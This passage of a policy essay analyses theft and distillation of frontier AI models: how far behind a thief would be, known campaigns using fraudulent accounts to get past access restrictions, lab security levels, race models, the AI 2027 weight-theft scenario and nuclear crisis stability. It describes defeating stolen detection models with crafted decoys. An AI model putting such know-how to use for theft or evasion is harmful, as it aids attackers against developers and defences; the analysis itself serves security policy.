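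Ord's argument is therefore good when a rival wants to use a stolen model throughout its economy, but much weaker when an intelligence agency wants to use one on a few hundred important targets.

### How far behind would a thief be?

Suppose that a thief takes a copy of the leader's best model every T months, and that each copy is d months old by the time the thief can use it. Between thefts the thief improves its models at a fraction r of the leader's speed. On the day it starts using a new copy, its lag is d. In each month after that, the leader advances by one month and the thief by r, so after t months the lag is

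d + (1 − r)t.

The lag grows to d + (1 − r)T just before the next copy comes into use. If d is 2 months, T is 12 months and r is 0.5, the lag runs from 2 months to 8 and averages 5. If the thief made no progress of its own (r = 0), the lag would reach 14 months. With r at 0.5 and a theft every three months, the lag would never exceed 3.5 months.

Whether a stolen or leaked model would be an improvement depends on how far behind the rival already is. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. It also finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. AISI looked only at hacking and compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that performed similarly.

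The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in five fields. CAISI scores models by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each problem, where a model's chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
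| AISI | two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier, hacking only, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | about 8 |

None of these figures is precise to the month. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. On the simulated network attack, it did worse than a model Anthropic had released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier even then. CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. The gap is also bigger than "eight months" may suggest, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given problem on CAISI's scale.

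Epoch AI's four-month average has a similar problem. The gap in scores was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

A rival will use a stolen model only while it is better than the rival's own. Suppose a rival can always stay within seven months of the leader without stealing weights, and that it steals a copy once a year, with d at 2 and r at 0.5 as before. It starts the year two months behind, falls back to seven months behind after ten months, and stays there until the next theft. Its average lag over the year is 4.9 months.

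| Lag without theft (months) | Average lag with a theft every year | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

If China's best developers are four months behind, stealing weights once a year would hardly be worth the effort. If they are seven or eight months behind, it would help them noticeably for most of the year. Theft also gains a rival nothing if the copy takes longer to put to use than the rival is behind, such as five months for a rival that is four months behind.

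The arithmetic may underestimate the gain for two reasons. First, the measured lags compare publicly available models. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for three months, a rival that seems to be seven months behind is really ten, and stealing the leader's unreleased model once a year would gain the rival five months on average.

The other is that nobody knows *r*. A rival whose lag stays at seven months is improving as fast as the leader, which seems to make *r* equal to 1. If it could keep that pace after a single theft, it would stay two months behind for good. But keeping pace is easier from further behind, where there are more published ideas to read and better models to distil from. A rival that was suddenly only two months behind would have less to copy, and probably not enough chips to do the rest of the work itself, so a value below 1 is more plausible.

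The measured lags already reflect some leakage. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, is one of six companies that American agencies accuse of distilling American models. Without distillation, Chinese models might be further behind, which would make stolen weights more valuable to their developers.

### What has been stolen so far

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, as Reuters also noted around the beginning of October 2026 in a report on letters by the American congressman Ro Khanna. In the best-known leaks, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, shortly after Meta had shared them with researchers, and an employee of a customer leaked a model made by the French company Mistral in early 2024. Foreign spies were not behind either leak, and neither model was the most capable of its day.

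Research secrets have leaked too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

Public reports of distillation are much more common. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

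Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the worked examples that DeepSeek used in training its R1 model. Even a third of the extracted material would be about 8 to 21 times larger than that, so CNAS exaggerates when it says the difference would be "by orders of magnitude".

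On 22 April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The next day the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, and promised to help companies defend themselves.

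The strongest official accusation yet came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

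The agencies get some details wrong. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, GPT-5 came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. The two American models could have contributed only to later versions of V3, and only after mid-2025. The companies' own disclosures still support the general accusation, but the error is a reason not to rely on the details.

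OpenAI has since described another campaign, which began on 1 July 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether one organisation was behind all the accounts.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know the developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they did not promise specific measures.

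CNAS, which wants a firm response, concedes that measuring distillation's effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The one suggestive case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and, according to the three agencies, trained using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. But Moonshot seems to have been after programming and mathematics skills, so the result mainly suggests that distillation doesn't transfer skills it wasn't aimed at.

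The short list of known weight thefts is probably less complete than the long list of distillation campaigns, because a company can see who is using its models, while a government that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI, says he is "90% sure" that both companies already employ Chinese spies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He thinks China could take the companies' work whenever it liked, so a bigger American lead would be worth little. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to the Romanian news report *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* from Antena 3.

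Coxon has offered no public evidence, and a company can have spies inside it without its weights being stolen. The effort that Chinese companies put into distillation also suggests that they don't have the weights of the latest American models, since a company that had them could run the models on its own computers and distil from those. But an intelligence service might have the weights and not share them.

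### How well the laboratories are defended

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts defences into five levels by the most capable attacker each would probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who try many targets and take what is easy. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority ones. RAND thought reaching level 5 would take years of further investment and would probably require government help.

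Laboratories have publicly aimed for the middle of this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not a state specifically targeting the company. That level of protection is roughly level 3. The attackers who matter most for competition between great powers are at levels 4 and 5.

Defences that only make theft less frequent can still be useful. For the rival that is normally seven months behind, a theft every year reduces the average lag by 2.1 months, while a theft every two years reduces it by only about one month. However, better protection for the weights does not prevent distillation, because the rival trains on the model's answers, which the laboratories sell.

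## Would expected leaks slow the race to build?

A government has less reason to hurry to build a powerful AI model if it expects a rival to steal the model once it is finished. The theft would shorten the winner's lead, so each side would gain less by winning the race and lose less by coming second. People have made this argument mostly in short posts on internet forums about AI risk, usually as a worry about the effects of better security. If laboratories protect their model weights better, as almost everyone in the field wants, they might speed up the race.

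Better security would not necessarily intensify the race, because theft also helps the trailing side stay in it. Extreme cases make the argument that expected leaks slow the race look strong. If anyone could copy a model on the day its developer finished training it, nobody could gain a profit or a military advantage by paying for the training. If nobody could ever copy a model, the temptation to race would be enormous, because whoever finished first might dominate everyone else. The real world lies somewhere between these extremes, and they don't establish that every improvement in security there makes the race more dangerous.

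### Two effects in one contest

Economists often model a race as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The version here is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI. If two equal rivals put in efforts x and y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). The prize gap, V, is the difference in value between winning and losing. If winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth −60, V is 160.

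One more unit of spending brings the first country an expected gain of Vy/(x + y)². It keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, which is what the unit costs. Its rival makes the same calculation, so they spend equal amounts, and

V/(4x) = 1, which gives x = V/4.

With V at 160, each country spends 40. Suppose that theft erases the gap with probability s, because the loser gets a copy before the winner can exploit its lead. Each country then expects a gap of (1 − s)V and spends (1 − s)V/4. If s is 0.5, each spends 20. This example illustrates the forum argument numerically. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

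The other effect appears when the rivals are unequal. Suppose each unit that the laggard spends counts only a fraction m as much as the leader's, because its models and methods are worse. The same calculation now gives

spending by each side = Vm/(1 + m)².

When m is 0.25, each side spends 0.16V, compared with 0.25V in a race between equals. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, so the laggard has less reason to spend and the leader has less need to.

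If a leak raises m from 0.25 to 1 and changes nothing else, spending rises from 0.16V to 0.25V. The leak slows the race only if it also shrinks the prize enough to offset this increase. If s is the share of the prize lost, (1 − s) × 0.25 must be less than 0.16, so s must exceed 0.36. In general, s must exceed ((1 − m)/(1 + m))², the square of the difference between the two sides' chances of winning before the leak.

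| Value of the laggard's effort before the leak, m | Spending by each side before the leak | Chance of theft above which the leak slows the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.247V | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.222V | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.160V | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.083V | 67% |

So leaks tend to slow a race that is already close and speed up one in which the leader is far ahead. It isn't obvious which kind of race the United States and China are in. China's measured lag of four to eight months suggests the race is fairly close, but its small share of the world's AI chips suggests the United States is far ahead.

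A leak may also bring in new competitors. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, together they spend V(n − 1)/n, which is half of V for two rivals and two thirds of V for three. With three rivals, the chance of theft would have to exceed 25 percent for total spending to fall below the two-rival level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

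### Leaks and safety

Rivals can also save time by skipping safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how careful to be. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, each team's capability is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

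Suppose that the two best teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by Δ, and that it chooses a safety level of S. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below S − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about S − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)S. It will let the leader win as long as

S − Δ ≤ (1 − e)S, or S ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. A leak that cut the lead to 0.1 and enmity to 0.4 would lower the safety level to 0.25. A leak that cut both to 0.2 would raise it to 1, which is completely safe. Leaks improve safety only if they reduce enmity by a larger proportion than they reduce the lead.

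A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to share any enormous profits they make. It lowers e without changing Δ. Theft also shares the winnings, but it removes the leader's margin for caution, so it is a much worse way to get the same benefit.

Stolen weights may also be more dangerous in the thief's hands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a "safety range", the most capable AI it can develop or deploy safely, and a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has developed or deployed so far. A developer stays safe as long as its safety range is above its capability frontier. Theft immediately raises the thief's frontier but raises its safety range much less, because that range depends on tests, tools and experienced staff that the thief doesn't get with the weights.

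Rivals also learn about each other from leaks, and race models differ on whether that helps. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied in 2024 how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace.

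The disagreement comes mostly from what the rivals can do with the information. Armstrong's teams run a single race and have no agreement to enforce, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by hurrying. Information is more useful to firms that are trying to restrain each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they can't see each other clearly, they end up in a war of attrition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A firm that secretly broke an agreement to go slowly would have at least that long before anyone responded. Spies who could examine a rival's newest model would shorten the delay, so leaks might make an agreement easier to keep, but they would do little good without one.

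Even a leak that erased the whole prize would leave two reasons to hurry, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates from the contest for the prize. One is impatience for AI's benefits, and the other is that part of the harm from a disaster falls on others.

### What companies do when rivals copy them

Economists have studied leaks between companies for decades, under the name of spillovers. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) modelled two firms whose research lowers their own production costs, with a fraction β of each firm's improvement leaking to the other. For one convenient set of market conditions, a firm's own research lowers its costs by

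x = (2 − β)/(9 − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

Its costs fall by (1 + β)x in total, because it also benefits from part of its rival's work.

| Share that leaks, β | Reduction from the firm's own research | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

When everything leaks, each firm does half as much research as it would with no leaks, but its costs fall by the same amount as they would with no leaks. When half leaks, the firms do less research than with no leaks but make more progress. Theft may therefore not delay dangerous AI, even if it reduces research spending. This result assumes that the firms discover different things. Copying adds less if two laboratories mostly find the same tricks a few months apart.

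Leaks may not even reduce spending. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that companies do research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use what others discover. A company with more to copy may therefore have reason to employ more researchers. Similarly, a laggard that expects to steal a frontier model needs engineers who can run and improve it, and those engineers will also be useful for building its own models.

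The closest economic parallel to stolen AI models is *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers. In their model, a laggard must catch up with the leader before overtaking it. Companies that are level have a strong reason to innovate, because even a small lead lets them escape the competition. A little imitation almost always speeds up growth, since it brings companies level more often. Too much imitation slows growth, because nobody can keep the benefit of being ahead. The simple contest gives a similar result, since occasional theft may be enough to keep the laggard close without making the lead worthless.

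Laggards don't always give up, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. If governments behave the same way, a leak that brought the laggard level might make it more careful even while it spent more. This is weak evidence, since the players risked much less than governments do, but it is a reason not to treat spending and danger as the same thing.

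Companies can also respond by keeping secrets. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that can choose whether to reveal that they have solved the first stage of a problem. When the firms are unsure how hard the problem is, knowledge spreads only if one of them succeeds soon after the competition begins. Laboratories that expect theft have a further reason to publish less and keep their best models away from customers. Rivals would then have less to read and less to distil from, which would offset some of what they gained by stealing.

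### A theft that starts a sprint

Many people who worry about AI expect theft to make the leader build faster. On the forum LessWrong, the user tlevin argued that it is very important to protect any model that could start a rapid climb to superhuman AI, because otherwise several rivals would have it and all be under pressure to rush.

Another user, habryka, disagreed. He thought not knowing whether a rival has a decisive model is worse than knowing that both sides have it. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a catastrophe, each will invest more to be safe, and the other will notice and do the same. He also thought developers would be much less tempted to rush if opponents could catch up almost immediately, though he considered this the smaller benefit.

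A third user replied with a scenario in which an American company builds a model that makes AI research perhaps ten times faster. The company has commercial reasons to build it, and the risk of theft hardly deters it. China steals the model at once. The American government then secures the laboratory, so later models are safe from theft. But China's research is now much faster too, and the United States races towards far more powerful AI to stay ahead. If the laboratory had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a larger lead and more room to slow down.

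This reply is the best objection to the forum argument because it distinguishes a theft that has already happened, which raises m, from expected future thefts, which shrink the prize. But a leader that has just lost a model will try hard to prevent more thefts. Suppose m is 0.25 and both sides think there is a 40 percent chance (s) that theft will erase the prize. Each spends 0.6 × 0.16V, or about 0.10V. If a theft then raises m to 1 and the leader's new security reduces s to zero, each spends 0.25V, about two and a half times as much. Leaks can therefore calm the race only if both sides expect them to continue and to include the models that matter most.

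The thread also gives a numerical example of how theft reduces the time the leader can count on. Country X has an AI that can automate 90 percent of AI research and is two steps away from superintelligence, with each step taking about four months at full speed. Country Y steals the weights but has a fifth as many computers, so each step takes it about 20 months. X isn't sure of this and thinks Y might need anything from 5 to 80 months. Without the weights, Y would first have needed at least 12 months to build an equally good system, so X could have counted on 17 months instead of 5 and devoted more than half of its computers to safety.

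The figures are too pessimistic. The 5 months is for one step, so X could count on 10 months with the theft and 22 without it. And if the steps turn out to be easy for Y, they will probably be easy for X as well. X mainly has to fear that Y has more computers than X thinks or uses them better. But X would still lose 12 months to the theft, which would leave it much less time to test its systems or negotiate. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for security, arguing that a healthy lead gives the leader time to get safety right.

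Counting a rival's missiles doesn't add any to a government's own arsenal, but a government that steals a rival's AI model to inspect it also gets a tool for building the next one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells the best-known story of such a theft. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by about six months. By early 2027 OpenBrain's model Agent-2 can triple the speed of the company's research on algorithms. In February Chinese spies steal the model by copying about 4 percent of its weights from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain notices, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get its copy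 running. By August the White House is focused entirely on winning.

Before the theft, China's leaders wonder whether to steal the earlier Agent-1 or wait for something better, because they may get only one chance. That is close to the worst case in the simple contest, where one theft strengthens the laggard and tighter security then protects the prize. Russian spies in the scenario also regularly steal research secrets, but Russia has no major AI project and can't do much with them, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that an organization needs related knowledge of its own to use knowledge from outside.

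The scenario is weaker evidence that theft *causes* a sprint. OpenBrain was already building as fast as it could, and China had begun to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 because its leaders feared falling behind. In August, the White House is alarmed mainly because AI now dominates AI research. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2 and the American government again tightens security. This time the race is mostly among three American companies, so the foreign theft does little to calm it. None of the three slows down, because it would lose to the other two.

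In one real case, stolen research helped to close a lead of this importance. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, gave its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was a close copy. The Soviet test in August 1949 came about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. Five months later, President Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952. This supports the idea that the leader in a race speeds up when its lead suddenly shrinks. It can't show how governments behave when they expect theft, because American leaders hadn't expected this theft.

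### When only one side can steal

The simple contest assumed that whoever lost would be able to steal from the winner. At present, models leak mostly from the United States to China. The distillation campaigns that American companies have disclosed were all aimed at American models, and an article in Just Security raises the concern that China's armed forces could benefit from them. Chinese developers give away some of their leading models, so nobody needs to steal those.

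Theft reduces the incentive to race by half as much when only the laggard can steal. Suppose that if both countries have the model, each is halfway between winning and losing. One-way theft then makes winning worth less to the leader and losing less bad for the laggard, but doesn't change the other two outcomes. Each side's expected gap between winning and losing therefore shrinks by sV/2 instead of sV, and every threshold in the first table doubles. With m at 0.25, the chance of theft has to exceed 72 percent for the leak to slow the race. With m at 0.1, even certain theft would not be enough.

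This may be too pessimistic if leaks later became mutual. If a Chinese company took the lead and stopped releasing its weights, American spies would presumably try to steal them. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would value winning the race less.

The winner would still have more chips after a theft, so theft may not erase the whole gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, about twice what the Federal Reserve's figures imply. If one-way theft is certain but erases only half of the gap, each side's expected prize shrinks by a quarter. But a laggard with few chips would not become an equal competitor. If the theft raised m from 0.25 to only 0.5, spending would go from 0.16V to 0.75 × 0.22V, or about 0.17V. The effects of the smaller prize and the closer race almost cancel out, and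 small changes in the assumptions could tip the result either way.

A government that expects theft to erase its lead in models may also compete harder for a lead in computing power, since spies can't steal data centres, power stations or chip factories. That wouldn't slow AI development much, because the chips a country buys to run its models can also train the next ones. In *AI 2027* the American government responds this way, with tighter limits on chip exports and a plan to seize the data centres of weaker American companies. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

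Some of the money would go into security instead. Guards, background checks and isolated networks slow research, so expected theft could directly reduce the pace. But a laboratory that spends enough on security to make theft unlikely also restores the value of winning the race.

Leaks might also lead governments to pay for training that companies now fund. Daniel Francis (2026), the head of a company that makes AI for police forces, argues in *Palladium* magazine that distillation and free Chinese models could destroy American companies' incentive to develop new models. Training can account for more than half of a major laboratory's computing costs, and a competitor that copies the resulting model avoids that expense. This much matches the forum argument, but Francis concludes that the American government should then subsidize training and keep the best models for its own use. If governments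 responded this way, leaks would turn a commercial race into a military one. Total spending might fall, but the remaining spending would be the kind that alarms rivals most.

### What recent spending can show

Investors evidently still put large sums into models that several governments could probably steal, although the argument, taken at face value, predicts that nobody would. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025, when no laboratory claimed that it could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Francis noted in August 2026, six months after the companies had disclosed large distillation campaigns, that the leading American laboratories were still remarkably well funded.

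The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was a better test than most, because it suddenly persuaded many investors that American leads were short. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. But neither Alphabet nor Amazon cut back. Within two weeks, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on equipment and buildings that year, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. R1 wasn't purely a leak, though, since its success owed a good deal to clever engineering. Much of the new spending was also on chips and data centres, where companies would put their money if they expected rivals to copy their models.

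None of this shows what companies would have spent if their models had been perfectly secure. They might have spent more, as the forum argument implies, or less if Chinese competition had been weaker. Companies also compete with each other for customers, and they can earn a lot from a model in the months before anyone copies it.

Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have even paid to train models and then given the weights away, which makes copying certain. They evidently expected to benefit in other ways, such as by attracting researchers or weakening competitors who charge for their models. Several Chinese developers of open models spend far less on computing than the American laboratories that keep their weights secret. This fits the forum argument, but those developers also have less money and fewer chips, so it is weak evidence.

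Political behaviour is slightly better evidence. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for a lead that lasts only months makes no sense. But in February 2025, as the gap was closing, Vice President Vance warned an international summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. American officials first reacted to a closer race by pressing for more speed, though they may simply have been slow to accept that leads are short.

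Government budgets would be better evidence than company accounts. A company may keep investing because its customers pay for each new model, even if China gets a copy soon afterwards. A government that paid for a secret model mainly to stay ahead of China would lose much of the benefit if China stole it. If governments start to finance the largest models, as Francis proposes, researchers could check whether they spend less or more after a theft.

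## Would a leaked model make a crisis safer?

In a crisis, governments have to rely on the forces they already have, so a leaked model matters mainly through its effect on those forces in a first strike. Two sides with the same model could still have reason to strike first, even if, as the hopeful view holds, neither should be able to use it to overpower the other. The two gunfighters in Wohlstetter's comparison were equally well armed, and each still had a strong reason to shoot first.

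As defined earlier, a government's threshold for striking first is *a*/*b*, its loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first. It does better to strike when it puts the chance of an imminent attack above that threshold. Suppose that two countries' forces are well hidden, so both thresholds are 0.95. The leader then builds a model that can find the laggard's forces, and the leader's threshold falls to 0.2. Suppose instead that both countries' forces are exposed, so both thresholds are 0.2, and the leader builds a model that helps hide its own forces. The laggard can no longer disarm the leader, so the laggard's threshold rises to 0.95. In both cases, the leader's threshold is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.95 when the model leaks.

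| | Leader's threshold | Laggard's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak, in both cases | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| After a leak of the model that finds forces | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After a leak of the model that hides forces | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both leaks produce perfect parity between the two governments. If the finding model leaks, either government will strike once it thinks an attack is 30 percent likely, whereas if the hiding model leaks, neither will strike unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming.

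The leader's low threshold was dangerous even before the leak, but a leak of the finding model adds a second government that might strike. If a bad crisis has a 10 percent chance of pushing each government's fear above 20 percent, independently of the other's, the leak raises the chance that at least one strikes from 10 percent to 19 percent. The true increase would probably be larger, because the leak also gives the leader more reason to fear the laggard.

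A general-purpose model could help with both finding and hiding nuclear forces, so the effect of a leak depends on which use works better and which is ready first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats confidence in second-strike capability as the deciding factor. He argues that governments that are sure they can retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems, while those that are unsure are more tempted, but he admits that there is hardly any evidence yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) both for the danger that AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles and for the possibility that it might make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

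### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines often have to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Horowitz describes how sensors placed in advance in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect submarines passing through. AI could also plan searches and pick out a submarine's traces from a mass of data. A US Navy research project, Task Force Ocean, tried to build ocean datasets and train AI systems to track submarines better than people can.

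But a submarine keeps moving after a sensor detects it. At five knots, it could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres a day later, an area of some 155,000 square kilometres. Something has to follow it, but small underwater drones have little power and can't easily send messages through water. Horowitz thinks that even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known routes, deploying enough sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

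Mobile missiles are easier to see, since drones can watch roads for hours and AI can combine their pictures with other intelligence. The difficulty is hitting a launcher before it moves away. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover that area. An armed drone overhead that can strike within five minutes would need only one or two such warheads. The attacker has to do this to every launcher in a large country at about the same time, while the other side moves and hides them. In the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly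 since then, but Russia and China are much larger than Iraq.

A thief who steals a tracking model doesn't get the drones, underwater microphones and satellites that supply its data. In the invented case above, the laggard's threshold might therefore fall only from 0.95 to 0.9, not to 0.2. The theft could also protect the laggard's forces. The laggard's navy could run the stolen model on recordings of its own submarines, learn what gives them away and change their speed, depth or routes. That would raise the leader's threshold. The leader could retrain its model in response, but it couldn't be sure what the laggard had learned to hide.

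China is much less likely to find American submarines than the United States is to find Chinese ones, and it has worried for longer about whether its own weapons would survive. A leak from an American laboratory is therefore more likely to help China protect its forces than to help it disarm the United States, at least where an attack depends on expensive sensors.

### Missile defence and warning

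*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also mentions the fear that AI could make a missile defence good enough to stop every missile. The effect on a crisis depends on what the interceptors protect. Better interceptors raise the rival's threshold if they help missile silos survive, but lower the defender's own threshold if they protect cities, as in Kent's example.

A leak would probably weaken the defence of cities. One of the hardest tasks in missile defence is telling a warhead from a decoy, and better software might help a lot. But an adversary with a copy of that software can test thousands of simulated decoys against it and build the ones it misclassifies as warheads. The defender would then be less sure of stopping retaliation, so its threshold for striking first would rise again.

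A leaked warning system is much more worrying. Horowitz notes that AI systems for detecting missile launches might be vulnerable to hacking or to false signals. A government with a copy of its rival's warning software could look for launches that the software would miss. If it found some, it might hope to destroy the rival's bombers before they were ordered to take off, which would make it more willing to strike first. So learning to fool a stolen model makes a crisis safer if the model guides interceptors that defend cities, but more dangerous if it detects attacks.

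### Hacking the command system

A stolen model could become a weapon soonest in hacking, because hacking needs much less hardware than hunting submarines. The best public evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 testing, which included a simulated attack on a corporate network. The institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking by some months, so stolen weights could give a rival a real gain in hacking ability, though for less than a year.

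None of this comes close to disabling a nuclear force. A corporate network is connected to the internet, uses common software and resembles thousands of others that a model has read about. Nuclear command systems are mostly separate from public networks, and some of their equipment is so old or unusual that outsiders know little about it. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one such system until 2019. An attacker would have to get into several independent systems, stay hidden for months and then, as in Fearon's disarming strike, make every part of the attack work at once without a rehearsal. Some arrangements for retaliation aren't on computers. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who keep them in a safe and open them only if an attack has destroyed the government.

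Smaller failures are possible, however. In October 2010 a badly fitted circuit card cut off 50 American missiles in Wyoming, about a ninth of the country's land-based force, from their launch centres for most of an hour. Officials said they could still have launched the missiles by other means. An enemy that could cause such a failure on purpose would still be far from able to carry out a disarming strike, but a government that lost contact with 50 missiles during a crisis might act before it knew whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

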